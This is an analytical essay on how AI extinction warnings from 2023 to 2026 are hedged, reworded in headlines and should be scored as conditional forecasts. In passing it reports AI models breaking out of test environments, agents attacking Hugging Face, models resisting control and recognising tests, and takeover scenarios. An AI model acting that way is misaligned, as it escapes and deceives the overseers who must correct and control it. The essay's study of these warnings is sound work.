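A professor of AI objected to this vagueness in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*. He knew many of the signatories and thought they meant well, but they had provided "no tangible scenario" for how humanity would die out. He reviewed the eight kinds of risk on the Center's website, including manipulated news and oppressive regimes, and found that only AI-designed weapons were clearly connected to extinction. He added that the Center's main example of these was chemical weapons, which are already illegal. He concluded that people who make such a claim have to explain it, and that without an explanation the public is alarmed but can't do anything about the risk.

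This is reasoned disagreement, and a fair criticism of the statement as public communication. Hendrycks could answer that naming a mechanism would have lost the signatories who favoured a different one. That would explain the omission, but readers would still not have a mechanism.

Defenders of the warning often add that people can expect to lose to a stronger opponent without knowing how it will win, as a beginner can when playing a chess champion. The comparison works only if AI becomes much more capable than people and pursues goals that conflict with theirs, which are the steps the professor wanted somebody to explain. The objection is therefore weaker against longer texts that try to explain them, such as the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

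### The charge of marketing

Critics who call the warnings marketing may mean that the speakers are insincere, or only that the warnings benefit companies. Kapoor and Narayanan made the second claim. They called the pause letter "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a product's power, and argued that it flattered companies by presenting them as makers of "otherworldly tools". A warning can be good for business and still be sincere and correct, so this criticism alone gives readers no reason to think the warning is false.

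Alex Hanna and Emily Bender came closer to the first claim in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They described official attention to extinction as the result of a corporate "maneuver" and the danger itself as a "fantasy of all-powerful machines". They supported this by arguing that language models have no understanding and cannot reason. METR's findings about AI's part in research at Anthropic suggest that this premise has become less plausible.

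The fullest version of the charge comes from the German organization AlgorithmWatch. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that while the tobacco industry defended itself by casting doubt on evidence of harm, AI executives talk up future dangers so that present harms look small and only the companies making AI seem able to control it. He points out that executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not observe it, and that European politicians were negotiating the AI Act at the time. Von der Leyen's speech is his main evidence that the strategy worked, since she praised the industry's voluntary rules soon after quoting the extinction statement.

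Several details weaken his case:

- He describes the statement as published by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Center for AI Safety published it and they signed it.
- Between quoting the statement and praising voluntary rules, von der Leyen asked for the AI Act to be adopted quickly, which was hardly what a company trying to escape that law would want.
- A company that paused alone would have fallen behind its rivals. Benjamin Kuipers, one of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought a pause unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop.

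Kayser-Bril also notes that even the nuclear industry never advertised its own potential for catastrophe. He takes this as a sign of how unusual the AI strategy is, but it may equally suggest that frightening customers and regulators is a poor way to sell a product. Hendrycks told Roose that some industry leaders had already expressed their concerns in private. If true, this counts against the idea that they invented the concerns for publicity. But his organization wrote the statement, so he is not a neutral source.

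None of this shows that the executives had pure motives. Internal documents in which they ridiculed the danger would be strong evidence for the charge, but Kayser-Bril cites none. He acknowledges that the executives more likely noticed that the message worked than made a secret agreement. Even proof of insincerity would settle only how much weight to give the executives. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who also signed, have given the same warning without running an AI company.

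### A book with a conditional for a title

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the condition first, and anyone who gives the book's full name repeats it. Editors can't cut it as easily as a condition at the end of a long sentence. But the title omits part of the claim, since Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Someone who expects researchers to learn how to control such a system before anyone builds it can reject the title and still accept the fuller claim.

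The book's title also has no hedge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz added one in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), where he explained "dies" as "probably everyone on the planet literally dies". He broadly agrees with the book, so even a sympathetic reader may not take its title entirely literally.

Yudkowsky had used a similar sentence in his *Time* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023): "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". The BusinessWorld column *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) introduced the essay as "a prediction of doom", then quoted two passages that state its conditions. This description is not necessarily a misreading, because the conditional amounts to a prediction for someone who is sure that companies will build superintelligence. But readers saw the word "prediction" before the quotations, and it may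 have affected how some of them understood those passages.

Critics have attacked both the condition in the book's argument and the consequence it predicts. The October 2025 article *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* objected that no existing system could improve itself autonomously, which mainly casts doubt on the condition. Cal Newport rejected the condition outright in the title of *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, though he was not reviewing the book.

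The policy analyst Dean Ball disputes the "then" part of the warning. He takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence will arrive soon, but according to *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to him on the forum LessWrong, he mocks the assumption that it will be able to "do anything". If a superintelligent system still needed factories, money and human cooperation, people might be able to stop it. When Matt Parlmer told Yudkowsky that Skynet isn't coming, he may have been disputing the "if", meaning that nobody will build such a system, or the "then", meaning that it won't turn on its makers.

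Denying the "if" does not refute a conditional. On Ramsey's account, readers judge the title by supposing that somebody has built superintelligence and asking what would follow. A critic who says that nobody can build it gives people a good reason not to worry, if he is right, but does not say what would happen if somebody did. The question put to the audience at Soares's Harvard talk mixed whether companies would build superintelligence with what would follow if they did, since they might fail to build it even if nobody stopped them.

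Doubts that superintelligence is possible are also a weaker argument against a ban than one might expect. If it is impossible, a law against building it would achieve nothing, but it would also prevent nothing worthwhile unless officials applied it to ordinary AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible, controllable and useful has more to lose from a ban.

### A prohibition that could end

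The Future of Life Institute launched its statement on superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Hardin (2026) reproduces the announcement in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". They included Hinton, Bengio, Trump ally Steve Bannon, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that over 50,000 people signed and describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

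The statement's warning is in its short introduction, which lists concerns including loss of control, national security risks and possible human extinction. The statement's two conditions concern when the prohibition could end. The wording "not lifted before" would let governments keep the prohibition after both conditions are met, whereas the announcement's paraphrase, a prohibition "until" they are met, suggests that it would then end.

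Two news headlines omitted both conditions for lifting the proposed ban, safety and public support. The first sentence of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) says that the ban would last until companies can deploy the technology safely, but it doesn't mention public support. The word "end" in AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) sounds permanent, and the article's opening sentence repeats the idea, but the next paragraph gives both conditions. Mowshowitz hinted at the conditions by including "For Now" in his title.

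The organizers' allies described the proposal in conflicting ways. In the announcement, Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. A few paragraphs earlier, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that "experts want to ban it", so journalists who wrote "ban" were using the same word as one of the campaign's leaders.

Tegmark also says that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to come from a poll in which 5 per cent supported the present state of unregulated development. The other 95 per cent would include people who had no opinion, and people who wanted regulation but did not object to a race.

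"Ban" may be a fair summary if nobody can meet the conditions. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or how to measure public support, so readers can see it as a delay of a few years or a permanent prohibition, depending on how optimistic they are about meeting the conditions. Its scope is also uncertain, because the announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the statement, as Jeffrey Ladish quotes it in Mowshowitz's post, refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks". AI would reach the announcement's threshold earlier, so the announcement describes a wider prohibition.

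Dean Ball made the main objection to the remedy. According to Mowshowitz, Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, and argued that any version with the practical details filled in "would not feel nice to sign". Shapira introduces him in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* as a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. His view is therefore some guide to official thinking, although he had left the government.

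Ball's point is strong, because a real prohibition would need inspectors, penalties and an agreement with China, and some signatories would probably object to each of these. Supporters can answer that people usually agree on a goal before they agree on a law. Researchers have since described what such a prohibition could involve. Ball understood the proposal and its conditions, and he rejected it for reasons that its supporters can debate.

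### What these responses can't show

The four cases suggest that a condition is most likely to be kept when it opens a short sentence, and that readers each supply their own when a text has none. But the texts also differ in their signatories, their requests and the state of AI when they appeared, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of form. The headlines are also examples rather than a random sample, and other outlets may have kept the conditions more often.

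The people who responded in public were unlike most people who read about the letters. Gebru, Bender, Kapoor and Narayanan study AI for a living and had argued about its dangers before, while most readers wrote nothing. Prominent critics are also a poor guide to public opinion. Several of them treated the warnings as marketing, but only about a quarter of the Americans in Public First's poll agreed.

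Misunderstanding is also hard to count from public replies. A long critique usually shows whether the writer noticed the warning's condition, but a laugh, a signature on a petition or a decision to scroll past does not. People who saw only AFP's headline about the end of a "quest" had different information about the proposal from those who read the next two paragraphs, and neither group left a record of what they thought it meant.

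## The warnings by AI researchers in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of data. Coxon wrote alone, whereas the organizers of the earlier open letters looked for wording that many people could sign. His most quoted sentence, though, was about what other people believe.

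### The posts and the first replies

In the opening post, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the third, he wrote that people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He then described Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first", because its staff trust nobody else to act responsibly. In the sixth, he said that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

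The implied condition is that the race continues. A reader of the whole thread can find it, but people on X often see one post at a time. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios interview with Coxon, that the first post had over 115 million views on 9 September. The third had 24.1 million when Zeteo reproduced it a day later. Many people therefore probably saw the first post without the sentence about extinction, let alone the one about a ban. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that the posts reached over 100 million "people" overnight, but the number of people is smaller than the number of views because one person can view a post several times.

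Coxon also gave readers a reason to distrust other speakers' hedges. Executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", he wrote, but express fear in private. Readers who believe him may take an executive's "could" as a tactful "probably", as patients do with doctors in the research Teigen reviewed.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He replied 83 minutes after the third post. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence".

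Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

These replies are good evidence that people in several laboratories held the belief Coxon described. They don't show what share of staff hold it, because colleagues who agreed with him had more reason to reply than those who didn't.

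### Conditions and probabilities

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on 9 September to explain why he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

Christiano argues that AI systems may soon take over AI research completely, and that each improvement would then produce more and better AI systems to do the research. If that feedback is strong enough, the result is superintelligence. He also argues that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and "if that happens then most people could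 die".

In a footnote, Christiano puts the overall probability of this loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. These figures are "all-things-considered", so they allow for the chance that somebody slows development. They also imply that he expects the danger to grow. If the first year passes safely, the risk over the following two is about 11.5 per cent ((0.15 − 0.04) ÷ 0.96), or roughly 6 per cent a year. He says the numbers express a subjective belief and don't come from a precise model.

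Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know what probability he would give to human extinction. He wrote that at the "current frankly terrifying pace" humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes.

| Speaker | Harm | Period | Likelihood | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Everyone dies | By the end of the decade | "Could" | Only in other posts: the race continues |
| Hubinger | Everyone dies | Within ten years | Above 10% | None |
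| Wolfe | AI goes "poorly for humanity" | None | Avoiding it would be "quite lucky" | The current pace |
| Christiano, footnote | Irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% | None |
| Christiano, main text | Permanent loss of control | None | "I expect" | Superintelligence without more robust alignment |

Hubinger's estimate had 40.2 million views when Zeteo reproduced it, more than the post he was answering. It was also the hardest to interpret, because he did not say whether he expected governments to step in.

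### How the wording changed

Headline writers changed who had spoken as well as what they had said. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) attributed Coxon's phrase to researchers in general. The next day, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presented Christiano as backing Coxon. But Christiano's statement does not mention Coxon, and OpenAI is unlikely to have arranged a board appointment overnight.

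Other changes appear in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), the technology blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), and the Chinese financial report *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”* ("Pentagon official rebuts Anthropic researcher's 'AI wipes out humanity'"; 杨). The table sets these changes, and a remark by the American senator Bernie Sanders quoted in Fortune, beside the original words.

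| Original | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon: the people building AI believe it "could kill us all" | Fortune: "some" of them believe it could "threaten human life" | Fewer believers and a vaguer harm |
| As above | Sanders: they "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity" | Belief becomes an admission; date lost |
| As above | 杨, headline: "AI wipes out humanity" | "Could", date and believers lost |
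| Hubinger: above 10% "within the next decade" | paddo: over 10% "this decade" | Period shortened by about six years |
| Hubinger: no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" | Stanciuc: Anthropic "has no plan yet" | Purpose of the plan lost |
| Christiano: "irreversible loss of control" | Chivers: "human extinction warning" | Loss of control becomes extinction |

Senator Sanders turned a report of what researchers believe into a concession by saying that they "admit" it. The word implies that the belief is true, though people can believe something false. Sanders also said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

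The Associated Press made the warning milder, and its "some" is easier to defend than Coxon's wording, which covers thousands of people he had not questioned. Chinese verbs have no tense, so readers may take the Chinese headline as a label for the topic, though in translation it looks like an unqualified prediction. The article itself keeps both "could" and the attribution to insiders.

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept Hubinger's ten years in its headline but merged two of his sentences. He first wrote that staff believe AI "could" kill everyone, then said how likely he thought it was. Because the headline attaches the number to "could", readers again can't tell whether the number is the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone or the chance that it will do so. The subheading joked that the odds were slightly below the New York Jets' chance of reaching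 the playoffs. This may have helped some readers, since sports fans know that teams with such odds sometimes succeed.

In its headline, Zeteo promised nine experts warning that AI "could kill us all very soon". One of the nine, Wolfe, had declined to estimate the chance of extinction.

Mills made a less obvious change at the end of her article, where she wrote that insiders are warning that "what they saw" could end humanity. According to Zeteo, Coxon had told CNN that he was worried about AI making itself more intelligent, not about today's models. Trying a current chatbot and finding it harmless therefore doesn't test Coxon's claim, though it does test the one in Mills's last line.

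### Shares and sincerity

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which made the charge that the warnings were marketing more plausible. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that the sales could value them at many hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors who hear that a technology could end humanity may doubt that it will and still be impressed by its power. This version of the charge doesn't require a deliberate plot, because employees who own shares may find it easy to believe that their work is the most consequential in the world.

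Coxon gave Mills an unusually good answer. He said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have become his to keep, so he no longer gained from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, which general excitement about AI could make more valuable. But he had publicly called OpenAI irresponsible and suggested that a ban on better models might be needed, which was unlikely to raise its share price. His resignation is strong evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong.

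Employees who stayed could offer only their word that their warnings were sincere. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1 per cent higher chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were frightened, not marketing. Zeteo asked whether they would still give up their equity once the share sale brought in billions. The doubt is reasonable, but the trade Thomas described is hypothetical, because giving up his shares would not by itself make AI safer.

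Coxon's accusation was limited. In Mills's interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He was worried about what would come next, arguing that people have to "cut corners" if they are under pressure to race. This warning is also conditional, and he blamed the race more than the character of the people in it.

### A reply from the Pentagon

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, answered Coxon at a defence conference on 10 September. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes him as saying that it is easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of thoughts such as "we're going to destroy humanity". He attributed such thoughts to fear of data centres and of change. Coxon had written "could", so Michael was rejecting a firmer claim than Coxon's. His explanation of why people are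 afraid also doesn't show that they are mistaken.

Michael argued that the free market, cooperation across the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. Companies have reasons to avoid accidents that frighten their customers, and recent events give his view some support. After their models broke out of test environments in the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were pausing some evaluations to add safeguards, as Fortune reports.

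Coxon would reply that competition is the source of the danger. A company that wins the race collects most of the profit, while everyone shares the harm from a catastrophe. The market also corrects companies after something goes wrong, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Both men value cooperation, though, and Coxon called himself optimistic about it.

Michael was not a neutral critic. He leads the military's adoption of AI and helped run negotiations with Anthropic that broke down over the company's demand for extra safeguards. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, and the company sued. Other outlets reworded Michael's dismissal. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) attributed it to "officials" and changed "doom loop" to "cyclical data center panic".

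### The critics' arguments

In October the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the public had accepted the industry's own story. He complained that journalists had shown little interest in where the claims came from and had assumed that people who make the technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" rather than the probabilities.

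Ball is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an authority on how armies, governments or power grids would respond to it, and the presenter could have asked Hinton how he arrived at his view. But the origin of a claim doesn't settle whether it is true, and Ball's examples fit poorly with his thesis that the industry imposed the story. He lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking among those who had warned of the danger, and neither was selling AI. He also accuses the industry of presenting technical progress as a law of nature. Coxon attacks the same idea, asking researchers in the last post not to accept that "it's happening anyway".

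Others repeated the older complaint that such warnings are a distraction, with a new example. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, accused the tech world of dreaming up "imaginary doomsday scenarios" and neglecting a real one that had arisen between nuclear powers. A near miss deserves attention whatever one thinks of superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the danger from superintelligence is imaginary. A slower AI race between the two countries might reduce both dangers.

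The psychologist Steven Pinker questioned whether the idea of superintelligence makes sense. After the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate, Pinker replied with an open letter containing four arguments. In the first, quoted in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), Pinker objects to treating intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If so, a system could excel at mathematics and still be unable to seize power.

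Alexander answers that he needs only a modest premise. He argues that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more capable than the last, that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below human ability, and that AI will therefore exceed it at some point. He cites doubts Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that later models proved wrong. An early model couldn't add one trophy to two, but an internal OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. He also points out that models that translate better tend to write better sonnets and make better forecasts, often without special training. This suggests that general ability is, at least approximately, a real property of AI systems.

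Alexander has much better evidence than Pinker on whether progress will continue. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, because a mathematical proof doesn't need a laboratory. AI might far surpass people in fields where a computer can check an idea in seconds, but advance more slowly in fields such as biology. That would be only partly reassuring, because hacking belongs to the first group and is one of the abilities Coxon warned about.

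### Company heads on slowing down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
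- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Within hours, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ABC News.

"Curb" is a reasonable verb in the title of *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (Chen, 2026), since Amodei wanted to restrain development and said explicitly that he did not mean halting it. In his most alarming sentence, he worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of" taking over the internet, given how quickly AI was improving. The summary of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* omits the later date and the word "capable", saying that rogue agents could take over "in as little as six months". But ABC News made the condition clearer than Amodei had,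 by saying that the danger would arise without a slowdown.

Amodei also compared the risk with and without a slowdown, which most warnings don't do. He wrote that if slowing down gained a year or two and companies used the time to advance alignment, they "could greatly reduce the risk". He gave no figures.

*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher with almost five years at OpenAI, challenges the second part. It argues that models now recognize so often when they are being tested that future experiments will reveal little about how they would behave unobserved. Researchers would then learn less from extra time than Amodei hopes. Amodei regards current models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, so the disagreement is about whether researchers can still learn from a model that detects it is being tested.

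In November, Amodei (2026) objected in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, which a figure such as Hubinger's does leave out. This view is also convenient for someone who wants to keep building, and Amodei called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

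Christiano's estimates were in the news again that month. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance, "absent any slowing down", of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The headline, "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government", includes "could" but omits the fraction and the condition. A day later Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported a figure more than twice the 4 per cent Christiano had stated in September. Christiano may have become more worried, but a takeover may not be the same as a loss of control, and a figure that assumes no slowdown should be higher than one that allows for it.

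### What followed and what the warnings caused

Some effects are certain because the people involved referred to Coxon directly. Hubinger, Wang and Turner quoted his posts, Michael discussed them, and Sanders endorsed them. But Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so he might have introduced his bill anyway.

Coxon's influence on Amodei's essay is less clear. The essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned, and paddo quotes Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Amodei gives two other reasons in it for slowing down: the acceleration of AI progress since the summer, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Coxon had written on 8 September that the attack made "pacing agreements" between American companies more viable, so people in the industry were evidently discussing the idea before he resigned. His posts may have led Amodei to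 publish sooner and other company heads to respond more quickly, but they were probably not the source of the plan.

Other events that week could have affected public opinion. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution on the day Coxon resigned, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety that week, but Fortune's report does not link his appeal to Coxon. The polls taken that month can't separate the effects of these events.

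Governments acted on some of the same concerns during the autumn. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced during a Chinese state visit. He also noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Diplomats usually prepare a state visit for months, so the hotline may well have been under discussion before September. The accord more closely resembles Amodei's proposals, but that doesn't establish that he or Coxon inspired it.

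On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. The report supports Coxon's claim that staff were more worried than the public knew, but it concerns the release of existing models, while he had warned about extinction caused by future ones. Employees who had seen the existing models resist control in internal tests also had a reason for fear unrelated to his posts.

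The clearest later consequence is a lawsuit that chatbot subscribers filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press described the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Critics who suspected marketing had dismissed the leaders' statements as empty, but the plaintiffs treated them as a commitment that would harm customers. The suit depends on those statements, but they concerned the pace of development, and Coxon's warning is linked to the suit indirectly, through Amodei's essay, whose timing Coxon may have influenced.

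## Dated scenarios and forecasts read without their conditions

Some of the warnings from autumn 2026 carry dates, and when those dates pass people will ask whether the speakers were right. Christiano's estimate of a 1 in 3 chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government, for example, covers one year and assumes that nobody slows down. Anyone judging it a year later will first have to establish whether AI development was slowed.

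### How to score a conditional forecast

On Ramsey's account of "if", a conditional forecast is neither right nor wrong when its condition fails, so only two of the four possible outcomes test it:

| | The harm occurs | The harm does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| The condition held | Evidence for the forecast | Evidence against it |
| The condition failed | No test | No test |

Bets follow the same rule. If two people bet on a horse on the condition that it runs, and it doesn't run, they take back their money. A harm that occurs after a warning's condition has failed still matters, because it suggests that the danger had another source. But it doesn't show how likely the harm would have been if the condition had held.

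Even when the condition holds, a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right. A forecaster who gives a harm a 20 per cent chance expects it not to happen four times out of five. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If no harm occurs, a 20 per cent forecast scores 0.04 and a 90 per cent forecast scores 0.81. If the harm does occur, they score 0.64 and 0.01. Averaging scores over many forecasts separates good forecasters from bad ones, but the average must exclude forecasts whose conditions weren't met.

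People who ignore a warning's conditions will think that heeded warnings were false. Suppose experts give 100 warnings, each about a different harm that has a 50 per cent chance of occurring if people ignore the warning and a 5 per cent chance if they act on it. People act on 80 of them. On average, 10 harms follow the 20 ignored warnings and 4 follow the 80 heeded ones. An observer who forgets the conditions sees 14 harms after 100 warnings of a 50 per cent risk, and concludes that the experts exaggerated more than threefold. Yet the 10 harms that followed the 20 ignored warnings match the experts' 50 per cent estimate exactly. If the experts had persuaded people to act on more of the warnings, fewer harms would have occurred and the observer would think the experts had exaggerated even more.

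A bad forecaster can benefit from the same arithmetic. Suppose the true risk is 5 per cent whatever people do, and an alarmist says it is 50 per cent unless they act. When they act, the harm usually doesn't occur, and he can take the credit. Only the ignored warnings expose him, because 20 of them are followed by about one harm, not the ten he predicted. If he gives a single warning and people heed it, observers can't tell him from a good forecaster by the outcome. They need other evidence, such as what happened in places where people didn't act, or how well his reasoning predicted smaller and nearer events.

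A forecast can also help bring about its own outcome. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Amodei's warning about jobs could have a similar effect if employers who expect AI to replace junior staff stop hiring them before it can do their work.

### AI 2027 and the year in its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they thought there were no good scenarios that followed events all the way through.

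The story has two endings, called "race" and "slowdown". AI Futures Project's *Our first project* describes one as an AI takeover and the other as "utopia (sort of)". The authors wrote the takeover first, then added the alternative to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Unlike most warnings, the story therefore describes what might happen both with and without a slowdown. But the two endings don't show how likely either outcome is, or how much of the risk a slowdown would remove.

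Kokotajlo and colleagues described the scenario as one of many possible futures. But they also called it their "best guess" and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", so readers had some reason to treat it as a forecast, and it is fair to check it against events.

The year in the title is harder to defend. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", co-author Scott Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in ability as AI systems improve their successors) had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and because "it would be annoying to change".

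The most likely year and the median year can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to 2026, 25 per cent to 2027, 18 per cent to 2028 and a smaller chance to each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028, when the cumulative chance passes 50 per cent, and there is a 75 per cent chance that the event won't happen in 2027. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the authors thought there was roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

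Someone who knew only the title of AI 2027 could hardly have guessed that its authors' median estimates for the arrival of such advanced AI were later than 2027. The scenario added a note saying so to its introduction in November 2025, more than seven months after it went online. The note also explained that the authors didn't know exactly when such AI would arrive.

### Revisions in both directions

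The authors have revised their dates several times, and the milestones differ between revisions. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its whole staff of human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers in the world working without AI.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
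|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median is 2028 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors of the update expect it in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially |

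During 2025 the forecasts had moved the other way. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* reports that Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third forecaster drifted towards FutureSearch's own more cautious dates, before Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" early in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not expected AI agents to get better at writing software so quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

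The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for the superhuman researcher to 2027 and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of that acceleration to AI. They calculated that, if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so much acceleration by November.

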